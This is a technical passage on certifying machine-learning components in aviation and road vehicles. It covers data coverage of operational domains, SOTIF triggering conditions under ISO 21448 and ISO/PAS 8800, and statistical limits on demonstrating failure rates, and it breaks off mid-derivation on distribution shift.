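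The rule about diverging aircraft also accounts for most of the 60%. It removes half of the combinations, because the altitude bins and the vertical-rate bins are each split evenly above and below zero. The altitude limit removes only about a fifth of what remains. Without the rule about diverging aircraft, about 153,000 combinations would be left.

The much larger earlier reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came from the two merged parameters. The ODD includes other aircraft climbing or descending at up to 3,200 feet per minute, but the data and the count include only level flight. A score of 100% would therefore show completeness for a narrower domain than the one in the table of parameters. Merging the previous advisories has a similar effect, because the system may give different advice in the same geometry depending on what it advised a moment earlier. Separating them again would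 multiply the 76,416 combinations by nine, to 687,744.

### Pairs of parameters under LM-16

Objective LM-16 sets a lower standard for tests of the trained model's performance. The applicant must confirm that it ran them "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", while tests of the model's stability must cover the whole ODD. If a pair means a combination of one bin from each of two parameters, VerticalCAS has only 19,280 pairs before any reduction. Each test covers ten pairs, one for each choice of two parameters out of five. At least 6,000 tests would still be needed, because relative altitude and time have 6,000 combinations and each test covers only one of them.

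Tests that cover every pair of parameter values can still miss dangers that depend on three parameters. If the other aircraft is level and 330 feet above, one's own is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, and 10 seconds remain, the two will meet at nearly the same altitude. Changing one of these values and keeping the other two can make the encounter harmless. With 40 seconds left, the climbing aircraft passes through the other's altitude long before they meet. The encounter is also harmless if one's own aircraft is in level flight, or if the other is 1,500 feet above. These three harmless tests include every pair of values from the dangerous encounter, so an applicant could meet the demand for pairs without testing that encounter.

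### Why a covered combination may still fail

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered when a scenario reaches it, whether or not the advice was right. They compare this with an older model of software testing by Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a combination meets only the first of these conditions.

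Correct advice at one point in a combination is also weak evidence about the rest of it. Each VerticalCAS combination spans 30 feet of relative altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second of time. The boundary between "climb" and "descend" advice may run through it. If the network gives wrong advice in a tenth of that region, a single random test there has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Narrower bins help, but halving the width of all three would require about eight times as many tests.

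Stefani and colleagues point out that the network's internal representations may place very different inputs close together or similar ones far apart, so tests that cover the ODD's parameters evenly may not evenly cover what the network has learned. Because every combination of parameter values counts equally, testers may also spend most of their effort on encounters that hardly ever happen. The team would let developers leave out very improbable combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees.

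### Parameters that have no order

The method applies to parameters that are continuous or that engineers can place on an ordered scale. Time of day qualifies because categories such as "dusk" and "noon" correspond to ranges of light level. Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical parameters, such as the surface material of a runway, and say these need separate treatment.

They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that binning depends on neighbouring values being alike. A test at a relative altitude of 310 feet is some evidence about performance at 320 feet. If a developer put asphalt and grass runways in the same bin, a test on asphalt would be no evidence about performance on grass, and a narrower bin would not be more precise in any sense.

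Giving each category its own bin, as the team initially did for the nine previous advisories, works for a short, closed list. It fails for a parameter such as the background of a runway image, because the list is open-ended and an omitted category leaves no empty bin to show the gap. Novelty data cause the same problem, since a count over the listed parameters can reach 100% even when a parameter is missing from the list.

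### What ForMuLA and MLEAP tried

Two projects with EASA tested earlier ways of measuring completeness. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* was a collaboration with Collins Aerospace on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system's properties. It mainly addressed objectives on the stability of learning algorithms and trained models, so data coverage was secondary. According to slides by Cofer (2023) of Collins, the report dates from April 2023 and its industrial example is a model that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment.

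According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA proposed dividing the constituent's ODD into subspaces and checking that each had enough examples. It supported this with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides every parameter's range into slices and places exactly one test point in each slice. Because the sampling covers each parameter separately, it can miss most combinations of them. With two parameters cut into 100 slices each, 100 points reach every slice but only 1% of the 10,000 combinations.

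ForMuLA demonstrated the check on only two categorical parameters, the pattern of missions and the operating environment. Its engineers judged the result by looking at a plot of the distribution, and they didn't specify how fine the subspaces should be. However, their example did include categorical parameters, which the VerticalCAS method excludes.

The MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, had a much broader remit. It reviewed more than 80 references and identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It tried the most promising methods first on small data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation applications.

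| Application | Data | Examples of measures tried |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | Numerical tables | Distribution of samples over distance, angle, speed and time |
| Inspection of aircraft for dents and lightning damage | Images | Entropy, an off-the-shelf data-checking tool |
| Transcription of air traffic control speech | Recordings | Speaking time by gender, for pilots and controllers |

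Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable the data are, so a region with high entropy and few examples may be underrepresented. The consortium also tried a graph of the combinations of features in each sample, principal component analysis, and neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the data activate.

None of these methods measured completeness or representativeness directly. The consortium describes the information they gave as "fuzzy" and in need of rigorous expert analysis, although it dismissed few of the methods outright. It recommends combining several, using the ODD to decide what data to collect and the trained model's behaviour to identify what to correct. EASA takes much the same position in the Concept Paper, which expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement.

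The methods worked better on tables and images than on speech. The consortium converted recordings into numerical vectors to analyse them like other data, but this produced no helpful results. It could still measure speaking time by gender and role, though this cannot show whether the recordings include a rare but critical instruction. The consortium concludes that its methods cover classification systems reasonably well and transcription systems much less well.

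## Finding triggering conditions in road vehicles

A coverage count like the one for VerticalCAS gives every combination of conditions the same weight, whether or not a failure there could hurt anyone. Road-vehicle engineers usually start by asking what the vehicle could do that would injure somebody, then look for conditions that would make it behave that way. The main standard for this work is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and engineers call the subject SOTIF.

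### Harm without a fault

An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken wire or a programming mistake, on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it works as its designers intended. This assumption is doubtful for a vehicle that relies on sensors to detect its surroundings, because it may fail to recognise a pedestrian even when the camera meets its specification and the software runs as written. SOTIF covers the risk from such cases.

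ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a performance limit, such as a sensor's short range. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the weakness and starts a reaction leading to hazardous behaviour.

Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is driving west shortly before sunset, and a pedestrian steps into the road.

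| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The low sun shines straight into the camera |
| Functional insufficiency | The learned detector is poor at recognising people against glare |
| Output insufficiency | The detector reports no pedestrian |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian, because the driver does not brake in time either |

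Nothing in the car has broken. The car has behaved hazardously even if the pedestrian jumps clear and is unharmed. If the car also has a radar that can detect pedestrians, the camera's weakness is dangerous only when the radar misses the pedestrian too. ISO calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

ISO gives the example of a driver-assistance system that steers on motorways while the driver supervises. One triggering condition makes the car steer wrongly, and another stops the driver-monitoring camera from detecting inattention. Someone can get hurt only if both occur while the driver is inattentive. If each occurred on 1 drive in 100, independently, they would coincide on 1 drive in 10,000. But a low sun could cause both, by blinding the forward camera and making the driver put on sunglasses that hide the eyes. They could then coincide on nearly 1 drive in 100, so engineers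 need to check whether triggering conditions share a cause as well as how often each occurs.

A driver's mistake can be a triggering condition. For example, if a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, the car may ignore a stop sign. ISO includes such misuse if it is reasonably foreseeable, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. SOTIF therefore covers a detector that misreads a stop sign because of peeling paint, but probably not one that misreads it because somebody stuck tape on it to fool cars, even if the camera receives the same image.

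### The four areas

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in them.

| Area | Known to the developers? | Hazardous? | Example for the braking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A pedestrian crosses at noon and the car brakes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
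| 3 | No | Yes | The detector misses people in front of a kind of mural that nobody has tested |
| 4 | No | No | The detector copes with a carnival costume that nobody has tested |

Developers try to make areas 2 and 3 small enough. When a search uncovers a dangerous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, so area 2 may grow for a while. Developers then move the scenario to area 1 by changing the system, restricting its use, or handing control to the driver. For the low sun, they could fit a better camera and retrain the detector, disable the function when the sun is low, or warn the driver to take over. Disabling the function narrows the ODD and helps only if the car can detect when the sun is low.

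Counting scenarios is a poor way to measure the four areas, which are usually drawn as shapes that grow and shrink. Suppose a team fixes 50 triggering conditions, each of which occurs on 1 trip in 10 million, and misses one that occurs on 1 trip in 1,000. If every occurrence is hazardous, the team has removed 5 hazardous trips per million and left 1,000. Measuring how much safer the car has become therefore requires an input distribution, although finding a triggering condition requires only a description of it.

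ISO therefore asks developers for an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. They may derive this criterion from traffic statistics. They also need a validation target, a result that would support the claim that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

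ISO 21448 already covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, but it offers little detail on how training produces them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to the learned parts of a vehicle. (PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a more provisional kind of document than a full ISO standard.)

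When a detector misses a pedestrian, the cause determines which of the three documents apply. If a hardware fault corrupts one of the network's weights, ISO 26262 applies, with adaptations from ISO/PAS 8800. If the sun blinds a working detector, engineers use the SOTIF method, along with ISO/PAS 8800 to help trace the weakness to the data or the training.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance but does not need to interpret the traffic around it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar system, a machine-learning model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. The paper applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors.

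Developers start by deriving safety requirements for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended inputs, including the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, and weaknesses found in operation. For the braking system, an allocated requirement might limit the share of pedestrians that the detector misses within 40 metres. The input space might cover the sun's height, the pedestrian's distance and the image's brightness, much like the parameters in an aviation constituent's ODD.

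The requirements may hold in only part of that space. ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly covers this case, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026). If the detector meets its target only when the sun is more than 15 degrees above the horizon, the car needs a radar or some other measure for lower angles. In the take-off example, the model's domain was likewise smaller than the constituent's.

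The data set's life cycle starts with a safety analysis, followed by requirements, design, collection, checking and maintenance. Engineers use the safety analysis to decide what data they need to prevent harm. For example, if missing a pedestrian in low sun could be fatal, they can require a minimum number of images of pedestrians in low sun, even though a representative set would contain few.

ISO/PAS 8800 also provides a model of AI errors and their causes. For example, the detector might miss people against the sun because the training set has too few such images, because the labellers missed those people too, or because the network lost precision when engineers fitted it onto the car's chip. Adding more of these images would solve only the first problem, and could make the labelling problem worse if the same people labelled them.

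Finally, developers assemble an assurance argument, which serves the same purpose for the AI system as a safety case does for the whole vehicle. An annex gives an example for supervised learning and, in the final draft from August 2024, includes "assurance claim points", places where the developer has to justify confidence in an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. For instance, a developer who cites tests on simulated glare would have to explain why simulated glare affects the camera as real glare does.

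ISO acknowledges that AI applications vary too much for one document to give detailed requirements that ensure an acceptable risk. It also leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 therefore assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for level 3 vehicles.

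The breakdown is difficult because an error rate does not specify how errors are grouped. Suppose a detector processes 20 images a second and misses each pedestrian in 1% of images, at random. A single miss delays braking by a twentieth of a second, which hardly matters. Suppose another detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in every image and always detects the rest. If all pedestrians stay in view equally long, both detectors miss 1% of pedestrian appearances, but only the second would regularly cause collisions. Triggering conditions tend to group errors this way because a condition such as low sun persists from one image to the next.

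### Revisions under way

ISO/PAS 8800 will probably not keep its present form for long. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and dropped two preliminary proposals for a successor at the same provisional level. On October 7, 2026, ISO registered two projects for full international standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) is to define vocabulary and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) is to set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Much of the detail on training data may therefore come only in a later part.

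The same ISO working group has also begun a technical report on how to apply the current ISO PAS 8800. The German standards body, DIN, lists the report as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). ISO 21448 is due for a second edition, and ISO's entry for the working draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), still excludes deliberate abuse.

### How engineers look for triggering conditions

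The search usually begins with experts. ISO 21448 directs them to examine the planning algorithms, the sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse. A common technique is STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which treats an accident as a failure to control a process rather than the result of a broken part. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes its use on lane-keeping assistance, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes a worked example.

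STPA has four steps. For the braking system, the engineers would first define the loss they want to prevent, such as hitting a pedestrian. They would then draw the control loop, in which the camera sends images to the software and the software operates the brakes. Next, they would list unsafe control actions, such as braking too late, or braking hard when the road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind. Finally, they would look for reasons the software might take each action. For example, it might register the road as clear because glare has washed out the camera image or a parked van hides the pedestrian.

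This works well for sensors, because optical engineers understand glare, but less well for neural networks. Engineers can write "the detector fails to recognise the pedestrian" as a cause, but they cannot use physics to predict which pedestrians it will fail to recognise.

Field data can supply some of the missing cases. Developers can search recordings for moments when a driver braked sharply and the system did not, or when the camera and radar disagreed. The recordings contain conditions that no expert would suggest, but rare ones take a long time to appear. A condition that occurs on 1 drive in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100,000 recorded drives.

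In simulation, developers can create rare conditions on demand. They also know where every pedestrian is. ISO notes that this is impossible in the real world, where even the best description of a scene comes from imperfect sensors. A search program can vary the sun's height, the pedestrian's clothing and the car's speed, concentrating on cases where the car barely stops in time. But any condition it finds may be a quirk of the simulator, so someone has to reproduce it with a real camera.

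Developers can also start with the detector's errors. They collect images on which it failed, use a network to convert each image into a vector, and group similar vectors. A person then looks for what the images in each group share. One group may show people carrying umbrellas, which the experts had not thought of. Another may have no obvious common feature, but a person who looks long enough at 30 photographs will usually find a coincidental similarity.

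A candidate from any source is what ISO calls a "potential" triggering condition until the developers establish its effect. For example, they can photograph or simulate the same pedestrian with and without an umbrella, at the same distance and in the same light. If the detector misses the pedestrian much more often with the umbrella, they have good evidence that the umbrella contributes to the misses and didn't just appear in photographs that were difficult for another reason.

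### Two studies from 2026

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of the search. AI agents generate layouts containing difficulties such as clutter, narrow passages or objects that hide other objects. Each layout is a structured text file, which the Unity-3D game engine turns into a simulated environment. The framework then runs the navigation software under test in this environment. If the software breaks a safety limit, the framework flags the layout as an area 3 scenario and records the result as evidence for a safety case.

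Calling these scenarios unknown is questionable, because breaking a safety limit shows only that a scenario is hazardous. The framework builds its layouts from categories that include narrow passages, so somebody had already thought of those. It can find that a passage of a certain width with a box at a certain angle makes the software fail, which is useful, but this is a new combination of known difficulties. Its files describe the positions of objects but not the details of an image, so searching them would be unlikely to find cases where texture or light makes a learned detector fail.

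*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* examines where a detector meets its performance target, a question that arises after engineers have identified triggering conditions. The detector finds cars in LiDAR data, which are distance measurements made with laser light. The data come from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives in which people have marked the cars. The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car it recognises, and a box counts as wrong if it does not match a marked car.

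This definition catches phantom cars and badly placed boxes. A car that the detector misses completely has no box, so it cannot count as a wrong one, and missed objects need a separate measure. They are also the errors that matter most in the example of the low sun. (Phantom objects are dangerous too. ISO's own example of a triggering condition is a road sign that a braking system mistakes for a car ahead.)

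Recorded data also limit how finely one can divide the conditions. If the target is no more than 1 wrong box in 1,000 and the recordings contain only 200 boxes in heavy rain, a detector that exactly meets the target would produce 0.2 wrong boxes on average. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence that the detector meets the target in heavy rain.

### How many conditions did the experts miss?

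A good measure of a search method is how many genuine triggering conditions it finds that experts had not already listed. Published counts are hard to find, so the claim that automated search finds conditions that experts overlook rests mostly on individual examples. In a fair test, the experts would finish their list before the search began, and a condition would count as new only if it did not restate an item on the list.

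Such a test could also give a rough estimate of what both methods missed, by a technique that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the experts find 40 conditions, the search finds 25, and 20 are on both lists. The experts found 20 of the search's 25 conditions, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all the conditions that exist, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{40 \times 25}{20} = 50.$$

The two methods together found 45 triggering conditions, so about 5 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because conditions that are obvious to experts also tend to be easy for a search to find. It also leaves out any condition that neither method can describe.

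### Triggers with no name in the world

Learned perception may produce many conditions of that last kind. A hand-written list contains things like rain, glare and umbrellas, but the detector receives only pixel values. It may miss a pedestrian because a dark edge in the background lines up with a shoulder while sensor noise blurs the feet, then recognise the same person in the next image, a twentieth of a second later. Any reasonable description of the scene would be the same for both images.

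A list of conditions can identify exactly the images on which the detector fails only if, whenever two images have the same description in terms of those conditions, the detector fails on both or neither. Adding conditions helps, but if failures depend on small details of the pixels, the description would eventually have to be as detailed as the image itself.

ISO's definition is broad enough to include such triggers. In its example of the misread road sign, the triggering condition is an unspecified "circumstance which leads to the misidentification". This use of the definition is correct, but an engineer can't put "whatever makes the detector fail" on a list of conditions to test or avoid.

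Addressing an incomplete list of triggering conditions can still remove most of the risk. For example, if a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 50 in low sun, and 2% of encounters take place in low sun, then low sun accounts for about 80% of the misses.

| Per million encounters | Ordinary light | Low sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
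| Missed pedestrians | 98 | 400 | 498 |
| Missed after fixing the low-sun weakness | 98 | 2 | 100 |

One named condition accounts for about four fifths of the misses. Some of the remaining 100 may be due to other conditions that someone could name, such as umbrellas, but others may have no common cause that a person could recognise. The number of misses without a recognisable common cause depends on the detector, and listing conditions cannot determine whether that number is acceptable.

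The standards deal with this remainder through statistics and monitoring. ISO 21448 has a separate clause on the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can drive a representative sample of routes and count hazardous behaviour without knowing what caused it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds that these methods largely apply to both learned and conventional components, but warns about over-fitting in learned ones. If developers retrain the detector on pedestrians it missed during a test drive and then repeat the test on the same recording, the result will overstate the detector's performance.

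Retraining can also change a detector's unnamed triggers. The new version may recognise every person the old one missed but fail on different combinations of edges and noise. Individual failures collected from one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next, although a named condition such as a low sun remains worth testing in every version.

Both ISO documents call for observation in the field after release. Under ISO/PAS 8800, this includes periodically reassessing the assurance argument and, if necessary, retraining and reapproving the AI system. But a fleet can report only the errors that are detected. If the camera misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, the car records an uneventful drive unless another sensor detects the pedestrian or the driver reacts.

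### Starting from scenarios or from data

In aviation, the data-centric method of Kaakai and colleagues involves dividing up the domain first and then working out what could go wrong in each part. SOTIF analysis starts with what could go wrong and works back to the conditions that could cause it. The order affects which mistakes each method is likely to find.

Starting from a collision quickly finds the dangerous VerticalCAS encounter that tests of every pair of values could have missed. But a search through road scenarios would be unlikely to reveal the kind of scaling error classed as an inlier in the aviation categories, because nothing unusual has happened in the world.

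SOTIF also suits road vehicles better because no short list of parameters can describe a street. Engineers can count empty bins for a collision-avoidance system's five inputs, but not for everything that might appear in front of a car. With SOTIF, they can concentrate on what might cause harm, though they may overlook a danger that nobody imagined. Dividing the domain into bins can reveal untested combinations that nobody had linked to harm, but only for the listed parameters. Both methods are therefore weak against novelty data.

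The methods are compatible, and road-vehicle engineers already combine them to some extent. ISO/PAS 8800 adds data set requirements to hazard analysis, and UL 4600 calls for arguments about both hazards and how well the training data cover the ODD. Researchers built SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-braking system, around a SOTIF analysis and a documented data set. For the braking system here, a hazard analysis might identify low sun, dark clothing and distance as important. Five ranges of sun height, four of clothing brightness and six of distance would give only 120 combinations to check. An empty bin might then show that nobody had tested the detector on a person in a black coat, 35 metres away, with the sun behind them.

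## Turning test results into a failure-rate claim

A developer can fill every bin in a domain and list every triggering condition anyone can find without knowing how often the component will fail. Estimating the failure rate requires tests drawn from the operational profile, the software-reliability term for the input distribution expected in use. If a developer picks test approaches for the runway detector at random from real approaches at airport A, the share on which the detector fails is an estimate of its failure rate at A, and the developer can calculate the uncertainty with standard statistics.

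### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the share of approaches on which the detector fails, and let the developer test $n$ approaches, drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A detector with a failure rate above $3/n$ would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the rate after $n$ tests without failure.

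A developer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support the earlier limit of 1 error in 1,000 approaches. The example detector fails on about 2 approaches in 1,000 at the foggy airport B, where it would pass such a test about once in 500 attempts. At airport A it fails on only 2 in 10,000, well within the limit, but it still has a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 3,000 tests. Allowing for one failure raises the number of tests to about 4,750, and allowing for two raises it to about 6,300. The developer has to choose the number of tests and allowed failures in advance, because testing until the results look good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

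That 95% is the minimum chance that the procedure would catch a detector whose failure rate is above the bound, not the probability that this detector meets the bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which gives that probability but needs a prior belief about the failure rate. For an observer who starts with complete ignorance, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has probability $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is one half.

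### A million clean tests against aviation's targets

One million independent images without an error give an upper bound of 3 errors per million images. Aviation's targets are per flight hour, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), show how to convert between the two. If a program receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with probability $p$, its chance of failing within $t$ hours is

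$$P(t) = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

At 10 images a second, $K$ is 36,000, so the bound of 3 in a million allows 0.11 errors an hour, or about one every nine hours.

For large aeroplanes, the usual limits per flight hour are 1 in 100,000 for a "major" failure condition, 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one. The fleet in this table has 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, and the system runs throughout every flight.

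| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running continuously | The whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years | 33 days |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 9 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 900 years |

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if a system meets the strictest limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

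Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion from a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a 10-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one unit on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 units. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

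Aviation authorities have mostly not required a failure rate for software. The $10^{-9}$ requirement excludes software faults, and authorities have relied on the quality of the development process instead, as Littlewood and Strigini note. They consider it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treat every other risk quantitatively. A failure rate is harder to avoid for learned components, since EASA expects the applicant, under objective LM-09, to measure performance on the test data and use the result in the safety assessment.

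### Ways around the arithmetic

Testing faster than real time helps in principle. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, could be shown to meet their target after 1.3 years of testing. They dismiss this approach for flight control, which needs 10 or more inputs a second, but a neural network that processes each image separately is easy to test in parallel. The billion-hour target corresponds to about $10^{14}$ images. A thousand processors, each checking 10,000 images a second, would finish in about four months.

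Nobody has $10^{14}$ independent photographs of runways with known positions, so nearly all the test images would have to come from a simulator. The resulting bound would apply to the simulator's distribution of images, and the developer would need another argument to extend it to images from a camera on an aircraft.

A second idea is to fix each failure and extrapolate the improvement. In a command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The common faults show up early, and those that remain are rare and slow to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program and found that the program would reach their target after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

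The extrapolation is even less reliable for a neural network. A programmer who corrects one line can often argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, although Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make the program worse by an unlimited amount. Retraining a network can change its output for any image, so failure-free tests of the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

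Engineers might instead combine two separately developed detectors and count a failure only when both are wrong. If each fails on 2 approaches in 10,000 at airport A and the failures are independent, both fail on only 4 approaches in 100 million. But fog is a shared cause, like the low sun in the motorway example. If each fails on 1 foggy approach in 100 and 1 clear approach in 10,000, independently within each kind of weather, the joint rate is

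$$0.01 \times 0.01^2 + 0.99 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-6},$$

which is 25 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in general terms: when some inputs are harder than others, even versions built independently will tend to fail together. The second detector is still worth having, but multiplying the two error rates exaggerates its value.

### One approach is not a thousand tests

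The rule of three applies to independent draws, and video frames are not independent. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft. It distinguishes two kinds of error in video. Some errors are isolated and disappear when a few pixels change, so the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. Others occur when the aircraft is in conditions where the network had little training data or the task is harder, so a run of wrong frames is likely.

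Suppose the million test images come from 1,000 approaches with 1,000 frames each. In the worst case, each approach succeeds or fails as a whole, so the developer has only 1,000 independent tests. The bound is then 3 failures per 1,000 approaches, rather than 3 per million images.

Persistent errors are also more dangerous than scattered ones, as with the missed pedestrians, because conventional filtering software can discard a runway position that jumps for a single frame. If the system misleads the pilot only after five wrong frames in a row, and frames fail independently at 3 in a million, the chance of any given run of five is about $2 \times 10^{-28}$. If errors persist from frame to frame, the chance can be as high as 3 in a million, in which case the filter doesn't help. Cima and colleagues ask for methods to check that persistent errors are absent, for instance by measuring average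 error separately in different parts of the operating space.

### Generalisation bounds and LM-04

The generalisation bounds that objective LM-04 requires are proven limits on how far error on unseen data can exceed error on the sample, given assumptions about sampling. EASA and Daedalean had examined such bounds in their first joint report, in 2020, and the second report repeats the form of the guarantee:

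$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\bigl[m(f(x),\hat f(x))\bigr] < E_{\text{in}}(\hat f, D, m) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the correct output, $\hat f(x)$ is the model's output, and $m$ measures the error between them. The left side is the average error over the operational distribution $X$. The right side is the error observed on the development data $D$, plus an allowance $\varepsilon$ for unseen inputs. The statement holds only with probability $1-\delta$, because $D$ may happen to be unrepresentative of $X$.

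One way to obtain $\varepsilon$ uses the VC dimension $d$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers, so it measures how easily the family could fit pure noise. For $N$ training examples, EASA's version is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For common neural networks, $d$ is at least roughly the number of adjustable weights. These are the results with $\delta$ at 5%.

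| Model | VC dimension | Training examples | Allowance $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with 10 inputs | 11 | 1 million | 1.2% |
| Neural network with a million weights | about 1 million | 1 million | 83% |
| The same network | about 1 million | 124 billion | 1% |
| The same network | about 1 million | 17 trillion | 0.1% |

A million weights is small for an image network, but even with a million labelled images and no training errors, a developer could conclude from the bound only that the network is wrong less than 83% of the time. A common textbook version of the bound adds 1 to the logarithm and gives 130%, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. That version becomes vacuous once the VC dimension passes about 37% of the number of training examples, and large networks are often well beyond that. These networks usually work far better than the bound suggests,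 because it covers the worst distribution and the worst model in the family, and training seldom produces that model.

EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large networks are often too large to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. It allows for sharper bounds, including some that first compress the network into a simpler model. *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the report on EASA's research project (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues), warns that some of the measures used in bounds based on the size of the network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used them to choose between networks could therefore pick the worse one.

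For now, EASA suggests bounds obtained in testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity but need a large separate test set. A standard example is Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the error rate measured on $n$ test images, where $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the margin for a million images is 0.12 percentage points. If none of the images produces an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003% on the error rate at the same confidence.

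Sharper training bounds would therefore help, but they would not make aviation's strictest targets achievable. Inputs that make up a fraction $2.9/n$ of the traffic have more than a 5% chance of not appearing in $n$ examples. Without further assumptions, no method can rule out that the model fails on exactly those inputs, so no 95% bound based on $n$ examples can be much lower than $3/n$.

The test set must also stay separate from development. If a developer tries 100 finished versions on it and keeps one that passes, the bound for that version rises from $3/n$ to about $7.6/n$. EASA warns that going back to improve the model may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Under objective LM-14, the applicant uses the test data to verify the bounds proposed for LM-04.

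### The price of distribution shift

Every number so far applies to the distribution from which the tests were drawn. Cima and colleagues call it a crucial assumption that development data and operational data are both independent draws from the same operational distribution. One can calculate the effect of departing from this assumption.

Let $P$ be the test distribution, $Q$ the distribution in service, and $A$ the set of inputs on which the component gives a wrong answer. Each answer is simply right or wrong (a 0–1 loss), so the error rates are $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of inputs:

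$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{B}\,|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

Since $A$ is one such set,

$$Q(A) \le P(A) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

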